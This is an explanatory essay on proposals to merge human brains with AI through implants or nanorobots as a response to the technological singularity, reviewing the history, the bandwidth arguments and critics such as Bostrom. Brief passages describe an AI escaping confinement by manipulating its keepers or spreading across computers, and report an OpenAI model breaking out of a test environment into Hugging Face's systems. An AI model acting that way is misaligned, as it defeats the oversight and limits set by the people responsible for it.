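# Merging with AI through brain implants and nanotechnology as a way through the technological singularity

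## What merging with AI means and where the proposal came from

Merging with AI is a proposal for how people might come safely through the technological singularity, a hypothetical period in which machines become far more intelligent than people and improve so fast that unaided humans can neither predict nor steer events. Its supporters want to connect human brains to AI systems, using implants in the skull or machines small enough to travel in the blood, so that people grow more capable along with the machines. The idea of a direct link between brain and computer began in science fiction. Well-funded companies have been working on it since 2016, and a few patients now have implants that do a small part of what a merge would require.

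### The singularity and the search for a way through it

The underlying argument dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

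Good was hopeful. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before 2000, but no one did. His argument also has a gap, because a machine can be better than people at designing machines while each improvement is still harder than the last. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by an amount *g*, and each later generation gains *r* times as much as the one before. The gains total *g*/(1 − *r*) and progress levels off if *r* is below 1, but they grow without limit if *r* is 1 or more. Good's definition does not settle which case holds.

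The word "singularity" got its present meaning largely from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress, after which existing models of the future stop working. He compared this to the evolution of human intelligence. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would have a similar advantage over humans. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in his 2010 lecture notes, *The Technological Singularity*. He also allowed that it might never happen, since computers might stall well short of the brain if single neurons compute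 far more than most researchers assume.

People look for a way through the singularity rather than around it mostly because Vinge went on to argue in his essay that nobody can prevent it or keep a superhuman machine under control. Every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage, he wrote, that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also didn't think people could lock a superhuman machine up. A prisoner shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would surely, over some years of the prisoner's time, find "helpful advice" to give them that happened to open the door. Nor did he think that building rules into the machine would work, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and it would lose out to unrestricted rivals. On his account, people can only influence how the singularity starts.

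The argument depends heavily on Vinge's claim that the singularity can't be prevented, which he supports with little more than a general view of competition. Not everyone close to the technology shares his fatalism. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing the most advanced AI development if necessary, according to Shivam in *AI singularity explained*. If slowing down is possible, merging is one option among several.

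A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. Vinge distinguished a mind that thinks like a person but much faster ("weak superhumanity") from one whose thoughts are of a different kind ("strong superhumanity"). He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would ever add up to a human insight. An implant that only made its wearer think faster would not close the gap with a strongly superhuman mind.

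Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI could endanger people without being hostile. If it were indifferent to them, it might use the scarce resources they need to stay alive for its own aims. Some supporters of merging hope that a person inside the system would keep human aims in it.

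Several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had already begun. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said so on a podcast in July, and Elon Musk posted the same claim that week. In October Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change. Introducing the text of that lecture in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) called it evident that the early stages were under way. By November Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported a similar view among Silicon Valley's leaders generally. They are using the word more loosely than Good or Vinge did. On Good's account, the test is whether an AI system improves its own successor without a person directing the work. As Shivam points out, Altman's essay of June 2025 described only a "larval version" of that process and said that it differed from a system rewriting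 its own code autonomously. When an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an expert consulted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* did not accept the breach as proof that the singularity had begun.

### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface is a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. A brain implant is one placed inside the skull. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and an electrode close enough to a neuron detects those pulses as small changes in voltage.

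The best-known example is the implant made by Musk's company Neuralink. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how, on 28 January 2024, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads studded with electrodes into his motor cortex, the brain region that directs movement. A coin-sized device sends the electrodes' recordings wirelessly to a computer.

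The recordings are of no use until software decodes them. In a typical set-up the user first tries or imagines a series of known movements, such as pushing a cursor to the left, while the software logs how often the neurons near each electrode fire. It then fits a formula that leads from the firing to the intended movement. The simplest kind is a weighted sum,

$$v = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n,$$

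where *v* is the cursor's speed in one direction, each *r* is the firing rate at one electrode, and each *w* is the weight that the calibration found for that electrode. More ambitious decoders use AI to fill in what the electrodes miss. In announcing its stake in Merge Labs, a newer company in the field, OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gave AI the job of interpreting a person's intent from "limited and noisy signals".

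An implant sends signals into the brain by passing a small current through an electrode into the tissue, which makes nearby neurons fire. Doctors have used electrical stimulation for decades. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve to restore some hearing, and electrodes deep in the brain ease the tremor of Parkinson's disease, but neither puts facts or ideas directly into the brain.

A brain-computer interface can have read access, which means recording brain activity, and write access, which means changing that activity by stimulation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) describes a brain-computer interface as a system for controlling computers with thoughts. That description fits most current devices but covers only read access. With such a device, a person can tell an AI what to do but still has to see or hear the answer. To take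 part directly in a person's thinking, an AI would also need write access and enough bandwidth, which is the number of bits of usable information carried per second (one bit settles one yes-or-no choice).

### A scale of closeness

People often mean different things by merging with AI, from using a tool they carry in a pocket to having a mind that runs mostly outside the brain.

| Closeness | Example | Does it exist in 2026? |
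|---|---|---|
| Outside tool | A phone with a search engine | Yes |
| Implant that controls a cursor | Arbaugh playing chess on a laptop | Yes, in trial patients |
| Implant that calls an AI model | A wearer thinks a question and a chatbot answers on a screen | Only in a loose sense |
| Two-way link that does part of the thinking | The AI's answer arrives in the wearer's mind as a thought | No |
| Mostly non-biological mind | Remote computers do most of a person's thinking | No |

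Altman sets a very low threshold for merging. In a 2017 blog post quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), he wrote that the merge had already started, and pointed to phones, social media and search engines. By that definition, nearly everyone alive is already merging with AI. The stricter sense requires a lasting link in which AI does part of a person's thinking, which excludes phones because their owners can put them down.

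Vance overstates things when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI fused into his brain. The device he describes reads the motor cortex and moves a cursor. Arbaugh can use that cursor to open a chatbot, as anyone with a mouse can, so an implant can already call an AI model in a loose sense. A closer connection would send the thought itself to the model. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, in an article on Merge Labs, reported that in October 2025 Neuralink began trials of an implant that turns thoughts into text. UNIAN also reported that the company wants to implant healthy people by 2030, which would let them converse with chatbots faster than by speaking.

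Surgery may not be necessary for this. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines a morning in 2027 when she looks at a graph while wearing a headband of sensors and is vaguely confused by its labels. A decoding model turns her confusion into a written request to relabel the graph, and an AI agent carries it out. She had just joined the start-up that hopes to sell the headband, so her forecast is poor evidence about 2027, but it shows how blurred the middle of the scale could get. She never formed the sentence that the agent received. The decoder composed it based on her reaction and what she tends to say, so some of the thinking has moved to the machine even though the headband only reads from her brain.

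A two-way link would also return the machine's work directly to the brain, but no one has built one. According to Observer, Merge Labs hopes to send and receive information by ultrasound and to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and it describes its schedule as "decades rather than years".

In the most complete form of merging, most of a person's thinking would run outside the skull on a "knowledge cloud", meaning the remote computers, AI models and stored information that a merged person draws on. The "provider" is the company or state that runs the cloud, makes the implant, or does both. Many versions of this idea rely on nanorobots, which are proposed machines small enough to travel in the blood and work beside single brain cells. No one has built a nanorobot that can do what the merge requires. Vinge saw that a merged mind would strain the ordinary notion of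 a person. He asked what happens to the self when people can copy and merge pieces of it, and when it can grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand.

### From intelligence amplification to Merge Labs

The modern proposal starts with Vinge's 1993 essay, which listed other routes to the singularity besides artificial intelligence. One was human-computer interfaces so intimate that their users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Vinge named this approach intelligence amplification, meaning the use of technology to raise human mental ability instead of building a separate artificial mind. He expected it to be much easier than artificial intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human, and improving a working mind ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then building one.

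Most of the projects Vinge suggested were modest, such as human-computer teams at chess tournaments and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He wrote that a direct brain-computer link of even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and might not require very precise placement of electrodes, since the brain can learn to use what it is given. Plugging into the optic nerve might yield about a million bits per second, but only with a detailed map of the visual system and an enormous web of exactly placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder. His best idea for that was to put the electrode grid in place while an embryo's brain was still forming, and he proposed trying it on animals.

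Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly the safer route, but admitted he had not. Enhancing individuals could create an elite that one of his reviewers found rather sinister. Humans also have rivalrous instincts that evolved over millions of years, so a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. Vinge, whom some supporters of merging claim as a forerunner, recommended the research because it might give people more options, but he declined to vouch for its safety.

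Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, popularised the idea and put dates on it. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that human and machine thinking would merge by the end of the twenty-first century. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) moved the merge up to 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept that date, as the trade magazine R&D World notes. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces, with paralysed patients as the first users. Altman published his post on the merge in 2017. He and five others founded Merge Labs in 2025, according to Deep Tech Week's *Merge Labs*, and the company launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors.

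The predicted dates don't fit together well. Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, but the company he had helped to found, which had been public for six months, was planning on a timescale of decades. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is fifteen years after the end of Vinge's window. Anyone who accepts the early dates for advanced AI and the late dates for linking brains to it has to explain what protects people in between.

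### Where the positions part

Kurzweil, Musk and Altman hold, for somewhat different reasons, that people will do better merged with advanced AI than separate from it. Some critics answer that the link will come too late, and that a human brain will add little to a system already stronger than people. Others object to the link itself, because it would expose a person's thinking to faults, attacks and commercial pressure in a way that an outside tool cannot. Still others would accept implants only for certain uses or once certain safeguards exist. People also disagree about whether anyone could really refuse. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors foresee humans who are willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

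Much of this disagreement is about facts. One question is how much information an implant can carry in each direction, and whether nanorobots, ultrasound or some other method without electrodes could carry more. Others are whether a sufficient link could exist before superintelligence does, and whether the human part would still contribute anything afterwards. Merging can work as a way through the singularity only if the answers on hardware, timing and human contribution are all favourable. Even then, it would matter who controls the knowledge cloud and what a provider could do to people who cannot think normally without it. It is also an open question how far a mind would still be the wearer's own if a decoder finished their thoughts and a stimulator supplied new ones.

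## The case for merging as the way through

Supporters of merging seldom set out their whole case in one place. Put together, it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans.
2. Nobody can stop this for long.
3. A superintelligence separate from people may have no reason to keep them.
4. People who join their minds to AI would grow along with it.
5. Merging is therefore the best strategy people have.

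Kurzweil, Musk and Altman each make part of the case for merging, as do three less famous advocates: Trent McConaghy, an engineer and entrepreneur in AI and blockchain; D. Scott Phoenix, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious; and Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy. They agree more on the conclusion than on the premises.

| Premise | Who argues for it | Who does without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will surpass unaided humans | Kurzweil, Musk, Altman, McConaghy, Phoenix | Ball, who expects great numbers of capable AI systems more than one vast intellect |
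| Nobody can stop this for long | Altman, Musk, McConaghy, Ball | Phoenix, who sets the question aside |
| A separate superintelligence may not keep people | Musk, Altman (in 2017), McConaghy, Phoenix | Kurzweil, Ball |
| People joined to AI would grow with it | Kurzweil, Musk, McConaghy | Ball, who hopes so but can't promise it |

### Why they expect AI to overtake people

Kurzweil gives the most detailed argument for merging. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he argues that information technology improves exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and uses it to predict human-level AI in 2029.

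His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from an estimate of computing power. He took 10¹⁶ calculations per second as enough to match one brain, which makes 10²⁶ for ten billion brains. By the mid-2040s, he reckoned, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the world would spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. Each year's spending would then add

$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{3}} \times 10^{26} = 10^{35}$$

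calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, uses almost the same yardstick. He counts 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, as one person's worth of computing, and expects market forces to keep driving the supply up.

This forecast covers only hardware and leaves open whether anyone can turn so much computing into intelligence, though that objection is much weaker than it was in 2005. More importantly for merging, the calculation does not address how to connect brains to those computers. Kurzweil expects that connection in the 2030s, but cheaper computing does not by itself make surgery safer or provide a way to reach a single neuron.

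Musk based his argument on AI's progress in games, as he explained to the blogger Tim Urban, who wrote the 2017 Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Google's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five, and about a year later it was beating top players every time. Musk expected AI to win next at video games such as Dota 2, where a player has far more possible moves, and eventually in the real world, where there are the most. An OpenAI system beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019.

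Ball's argument rests on a weaker claim. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, written around the start of 2024, he doubts that machine intelligence can grow without limit. But he thinks everyone will soon have a personal AI assistant with expertise in every technical field, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a hundred people, then a thousand. The quantity of AI would transform the world even if no single system were much more intelligent than a clever person.

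Advocates put less effort into showing that AI development can't be stopped. Altman wrote in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. Musk told Urban in 2015 that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI at all, but by 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect and that he would have to help develop it well. McConaghy dismisses slowing down with the phrase "no actual brakes". Ball does give a reason, which is that software costs nothing to copy, so a hard limit would commit governments to policing its distribution everywhere, by violence if necessary. The alternatives he sees are to put every AI data centre under a global institution or to destroy them all.

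Altman's principle is about what happens eventually, but a strategy for surviving the singularity has to deal with the next few decades. Merge Labs itself expects to need decades. If it does, delaying AI by twenty years could decide whether the link is ready in time, and such a delay is compatible with superhuman AI arriving eventually. Ball's point is mostly about what a limit would sacrifice. He may be right that it would sacrifice too much, but anyone who thinks superintelligence might wipe people out would presumably accept large sacrifices.

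### Why a separate superintelligence might not keep people

Altman argued in 2017 that if two species both want to be dominant, they will come into conflict, so people should want a single team whose members care about one another's well-being. Otherwise, he foresaw humans becoming the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Humanity would then fade into a side branch of evolution.

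He doesn't explain why an AI would want to be dominant. People have that ambition because they evolved by competing, but a machine may not have it. The Singularity Institute's argument about indifference is stronger because it requires only that an AI and people need some of the same scarce resources.

Musk compares humanity's position with that of apes. In remarks that Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes, he said that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into very small habitats. He told Urban that people who don't merge might end up as something like house cats, and added that this would be a good outcome. He fears both that a small group will monopolise AI and that the AI itself will escape control. He thinks an AI is more likely to turn on people the more it is "other" to them, and that merging would remove this otherness. Merging would also spread power,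 since billions of people would each have an AI extension of their own and could keep one another in check.

Phoenix made a similar case at the TED conference in April 2026. According to the machine-written summary in Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), he argued that an AI that stays separate from people replaces them, because it gets smarter, faster and cheaper every week. He sees merging with AI as the next union like the one that gave rise to complex life. About two billion years ago, one cell took in another, and the inner cell's descendants became mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. He also warned that such unions fail if the parts stop serving the whole, as cancer cells do.

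The example is less comforting than it sounds. The bacteria that moved in gave up most of their genes to the host. Their descendants live in nearly every cell of the human body, but they can't live outside the host and don't control the cells they live in. A merger can be a great success for the combined organism and leave one partner with very little say, and Phoenix's comparison doesn't show which partner people would be.

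Kurzweil doesn't share the fear. He sees AI as something people made to extend themselves, not as an alien invader, and he considers thinking with it the next step in human evolution, much as learning to use tools was for our ancestors. In the interview that accompanies Miles's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*, he expects future conflicts to be between groups of humans, each enhanced by AI. Asked about the existential threat from AI, he named governance and social systems as the main strategy, along with democracy, liberty and mutual respect. He is the best-known advocate of merging, but he didn't present it in that interview as a safety plan. He wants it because he thinks it would make people funnier, more loving and more different from one another.

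Ball's argument also doesn't assume a hostile AI. He worries that billions of AI systems, all working for their owners, will interact in ways nobody understands, and that people will lose control of events. He thinks augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with the flood of information and invention. This seems to me the easiest version to believe, because it holds even if every AI obeys its owner. It also requires less advanced technology. Ball writes mostly about non-invasive devices, and concedes that a breakthrough in user interface design might be all people need.

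### What growing with the machine would mean

Merging would be useless unless people who joined themselves to AI grew with it. Kurzweil's explanation of how they might do so starts with the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain. He pictures it as a hierarchy of about 300 million modules, with simple patterns at the bottom and abstract ideas at the top. Evolution enlarged it in early humans, and he thinks the extra levels made language, art and science possible. Connecting it to the cloud would add more levels, which the size of the skull would not limit.

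In the interview he imagines that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, is approaching and he needs something clever to say. His brain's 300 million modules aren't enough, so he briefly uses a billion in the cloud. Nanorobots in the brain's capillaries would make the connection in the 2030s. After that, only the non-biological part of a person's thinking would keep growing, until most thinking took place outside the brain.

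Musk describes three layers. The limbic system, a set of older brain structures, deals with emotion and drives. The cortex reasons and plans. A digital "tertiary layer" would sit above both. Musk told Urban that people already have one in their phones and laptops, but that using two thumbs to reach it is like communicating through a tiny straw. An implant would speed up that communication and connect the brain to a customised AI in the cloud.

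Urban describes how merging is supposed to feel. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, when the AI layer solved a problem, its owner would feel that they had solved it themselves, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like their own indecision. Urban admits that he found this hard to imagine. He would grasp it for a moment, then go back to picturing someone else's voice in his head.

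Musk's case for merging rests on how little bandwidth people have. In a 2024 interview quoted in MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, he said that a person puts out less than one bit per second on average over a whole day. Teslarati reports his estimate for typing as 10 bits per second. In September 2026 he told Chinese state television that the human peak is about 100 bits per second, against trillions for computers, and that for an AI, talking to a person is like a person talking to a tree. These figures differ because the first is an average, the second is for a typical activity and the third is a maximum. In the same television interview, reported in 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he said that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment of people and machines. He also admitted that present implants fall far short of the link he has in mind.

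McConaghy wants people to have what he calls a competitive substrate, a substrate being the physical stuff that a mind runs on. Brains can't compete with silicon for long, so he would move people on to silicon by degrees. His route begins with things that people might buy anyway:

- headphones that help their wearer concentrate, and glasses that show subtitles
- silent messaging, in which a person sends a text by thinking it or by moving their eyes, and reads the reply on their glasses
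- "perfect memory", in which the glasses record everything and the wearer calls up any scene at will
- conversations in pictures, which an AI draws from what each person has in mind

McConaghy predicts that customers will then want more than such devices can give, partly because they will see patients with implants doing better. They will accept implants, or optogenetics, a technique that alters neurons genetically so that light can control them. He estimates that a silicon "co-brain" offers at least a hundred times the storage and computing power of a biological one, but a slow link between the two limits it. As the link improves, he expects the silicon half to catch up with the biological half and then far surpass it. The last stage is pure silicon. He insists that it is "all still you" throughout, arguing that a bicycle or a keyboard also becomes part of its user.

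### Whether a faster connection would be enough

Urban asked Musk whether a computer would still think vastly faster than a person, even one with a whole-brain interface. Musk agreed that it would. He said more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

By Musk's own numbers, a person's output peaks at 100 bits per second, while a computer can exchange a trillion. If an implant raised that peak a thousandfold, to 100,000 bits per second, the computer would still be ten million times faster. Musk warned Urban that an AI will "just go by itself" if people are too slow to talk to, and it is hard to see why it would wait for them even at the higher speed.

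Urban's essay includes a chart by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf that puts human thinking at about 30 bits per second. Such estimates depend heavily on what is counted, but if deliberate thought runs at anything like that rate, a wider channel out of the brain would soon have more capacity than deliberate thought could fill.

Receiving information through an implant is different from understanding it. Urban and the technologist Ramez Naam distinguished four things that a link to the cloud might do. It might show a fact as text in the mind's eye, bring it to mind like a memory after a second's delay, or bring it to mind instantly, so that the person couldn't tell whether it came from the cloud or their own brain. Or it might give them real understanding, so that someone who downloaded *Moby Dick* would have opinions about its themes, as if they had read it. Naam thought this last ability would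 take a very long time to develop, if it ever came. Yet growing with AI requires it, because a person with instant access to every fact might still follow a superintelligence's reasoning no better than before.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, brings out a further difficulty. Suppose a person and an AI work on something together. Let *s* be the share of the work that has to go through the person's brain at its usual speed, and let the AI do the rest *k* times faster than the person could. Together they are faster than the person alone by a factor of

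$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}.$$

If *s* is one tenth, the speedup never reaches 10, however large *k* becomes. For the pair to work a thousand times faster than a person, the brain's share has to fall below a thousandth. Better implants can't raise this limit, because the formula already assumes that the link takes no time. A merged person can therefore keep up with an AI working alone only by taking part in almost none of the thinking.

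The advocates' best answer is that a person could do only a small share of the work and still do the most important part, choosing the goals. Musk compares the person's role to that of the limbic system. The cortex does far more sophisticated reasoning than the limbic system, but spends much of its time satisfying limbic drives, such as those for food, company and safety. Ball compares the person to the head of a vast organisation, who does hardly any of its work but chooses its goals. If a merged person chose their AI's goals in this way, their slowness wouldn't matter. Their intellect might stay much as it is, but they could get more done as the AI became more capable.

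This is a decent answer, though it changes what the bandwidth is for. A chief executive doesn't keep control of a company by talking faster than the staff. The limbic system and the cortex evolved together in one body and can't survive without each other, whereas an AI in the cloud would run without any particular wearer. Alignment would keep it working for that wearer, and a fast implant doesn't by itself provide alignment. Musk is right that faster communication would help when an AI has misunderstood what someone wants, because they could correct it sooner and in more detail. It would do little about an AI that understands them perfectly but pursues a different goal. Musk has been more careful about this than some of his admirers. In the remarks that Teslarati quotes, he said a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem".

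Kurzweil and McConaghy can reply differently, by letting the brain's share of the thinking fall to zero. If the layers in the cloud are as much a part of the person as the neurons are, then the person isn't slowing anything down and grows with AI, because most of the person is AI. This answers the objection from Amdahl's law. But it makes the premise true only for those who accept that the result is still the same person, and better hardware won't settle that question.

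### Why merge and not do something else

Even if merged people did grow, somebody else could still build the separate superintelligence that Musk and Altman fear, with no human in it. Merged people would have to be able to compete with it, or enough people would have to merge that nobody wanted to build one. This is why McConaghy asks for a *competitive* substrate. Musk likewise told Urban that digital superintelligence mustn't get too far ahead of the merged interface. That condition would be hard to meet if, as Musk also thinks, nobody can slow AI down.

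Of the six, only McConaghy argues for merging by rejecting the alternatives one by one. People could accept that evolution has moved on from humans, but they want a part in the future. They could confine the AI, but a smart AI will spread itself across many computers where nobody can unplug it, and stronger confinement fails because humans are gullible. Giving everyone AI as fast as possible doesn't stop it from overtaking them. McConaghy's only response to the idea of asking an AI to solve the problem is a clown emoji. Adding safety rules to a finished system leads to endless jailbreaks, tricks that get an AI to ignore its rules.

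McConaghy raises no objection to one option on his list, which is to align an AI as it grows, starting with a system about as capable as one person, so that nobody ever has to align something a thousand times smarter from scratch. He then says the competitive substrate "has promise", but never compares the two options. Because his argument by elimination leaves both open, it doesn't show that either is the best.

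In 2017 Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* instead proposes first solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He still expects a merge, but one that "happens slowly", with true high-bandwidth interfaces perhaps arriving around 2035. He thinks many people will go on living much as they do now and some will probably choose to "plug in". If AI systems reliably did what people collectively want, people would not need a merge to avoid conflict with AI and survive, though it would still be an attractive product.

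Even Altman's 2017 post supports brain implants less than people who quote it tend to suggest. He wrote that the merge could take many forms, and that we might plug electrodes into our brains or just become very close friends with a chatbot. He favored merging because he thought people and AI should be on one team. Friendship with a chatbot might achieve that without surgery, if the chatbot were trustworthy.

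### Competition and commercial interest

Phoenix has an argument for people who find the rest of the case unconvincing. He told his audience that someone at work will get an implant first, and that others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (Politico, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). McConaghy expects the same of countries. He predicts that Western governments will either allow implants because of the danger from AI or see smaller, more ambitious nations go first.

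Public interest in brain implants seems low, but it could grow, starting with medical use. Miles cites a survey in which 72 per cent of Americans had no interest in an implant that would improve their memory or mental capacity, but many people said much the same about mobile phones. Miles also reports that the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the psychologist Gary Marcus compare brain implants to breast implants, which surgeons developed for patients after mastectomy and which healthy people then wanted too. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's programme to build superintelligence, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something similar can augment the children's intelligence.

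Phoenix may well be right about how people would behave, but that doesn't mean they would be better off. If an implant helps its wearer mainly by putting them ahead of colleagues, the advantage disappears once the colleagues have implants too, and everybody is left with the cost and the risk. Competition like this can push a whole population into something that few of them would have chosen together. Ball, who favours the merge, finds this the most worrying part of it. He hopes people will be able to opt out for medical, family or religious reasons, but doubts that market forces alone will make this possible.

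Several people who argue for merging stand to gain if others accept the case. Musk has Neuralink and Altman has Merge Labs, and both also build the AI that the implants are meant to protect people from. Kurzweil joined the field commercially in September 2026, when he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with a magnetic cap (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. At the same event, Kurzweil said that smartphones slow down people's access to AI and that the aim is to merge them with the brain.

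These financial interests don't make the arguments wrong. Kurzweil and Altman were both predicting the merge years before they had a stake in it, so money doesn't explain where the beliefs came from. The interests matter most for the claim that nobody can stop AI from surpassing people. Musk and Altman are among the few who could help slow it, but their businesses would suffer if they did, so when they call it unstoppable they are partly predicting their own behaviour.

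## The case that merging comes too late and adds too little

Many people who accept that AI will overtake unaided humans still doubt that merging would help. They expect superintelligence to arrive before a good enough link between brains and computers, or they think the brain would contribute little even with such a link.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which critics have cited against Musk's plan for Neuralink. Bostrom was comparing the routes by which superintelligence might come about, and concluded that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to be one of them. The pseudonymous writer niplav points out in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that the chapter doesn't address whether implants would make AI safer. An implant could help people supervise an AI without making anyone superintelligent. But Bostrom's argument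 bears directly on the claim that people joined to AI would grow with it.

### What an implant adds to eyes and hands

Bostrom first points out that surgically implanted electrodes in the brain can cause infection and bleeding, and can slip out of place. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Someone with a severe tremor may accept these risks, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return. Bostrom doubts that there is one, because healthy people can already get most of what an implant might offer by using an ordinary computer.

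An implant that picked up inner speech, for example, would do roughly the job of a microphone with speech-recognition software. In the other direction, the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is there to interpret them. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives a figure for comparison. According to that 2026 paper, an implant can spare about 10 milliwatts for communication, and conventional radio of the kind in Neuralink's N1 implant uses about 10 nanojoules per bit, so the link can carry only about

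$$\frac{10^{-2}\ \text{watts}}{10^{-8}\ \text{joules per bit}} = 10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

More efficient radios would raise that limit. The N1 also sends data out of the brain, so it doesn't do the same job as the eye. But an implant that sent data into the brain would have to be much faster than the N1 to beat looking at a screen.

If headbands or ultrasound make surgery unnecessary, Bostrom's worry about medical risk mostly goes away. His point about eyes and hands still applies, because a headband, like an implant, has to offer something that a screen and a microphone can't.

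Supporters can reply that the brain is plastic, meaning that it rewires itself with experience. An infant's brain gradually learns to interpret signals from the eyes and ears, and an adult's might learn to interpret signals from an implant. Bostrom answers that if a brain can find the patterns in a new stream of data, it could use the same ability without an operation, by seeing the data as pictures or hearing it as sounds.

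Bostrom does describe one experiment that a screen couldn't reproduce. Researchers recorded from a dozen or two electrodes in one part of a rat's hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, and stimulated a similar number of neurons in another part. A processor learned to distinguish the firing patterns for two memories, "right lever" and "left lever". When the researchers blocked the natural connection between the two parts, the device restored the rat's memory. It could also make the rat better at the task than normal by sending an unusually clear version of the pattern. This was real enhancement, but only for a choice between two levers. Bostrom asks how well the method would scale to more memories, and whether it would help people, who can already use pen and paper.

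### Getting the brain to understand

Bostrom thinks human intelligence is limited mainly by how quickly the brain can make sense of data, so delivering the data faster would change little. Removing that limit would require upgrading the parts of the brain that make sense of data, which is nearly all of it. But a device that could do the work of a whole brain would itself be a human-level AI, and it would not need to be implanted in anyone.

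Bostrom has a similar objection to downloading knowledge. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing an idea, spread over many neurons and shaped by that person's experience. People communicate despite these differences by turning thoughts into language. An interface that skipped language would have to read the firing patterns in one brain, interpret them, and produce patterns with the same meaning in another brain, all in real time. He thought this was probably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Anyone who understood the brain well enough to do it could use that understanding to build an AI directly.

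Software has since weakened part of this argument. Jiang (2026) reports in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that recent systems decode attempted speech at high rates and reconstruct some of the meaning of language that a person hears or imagines. These systems learn from examples, so their makers don't need a full theory of how the brain stores meaning. A reader of niplav's essay suggests that narrow AI systems could translate between brains, and that the linked people might then become superintelligent together without anyone building a general AI.

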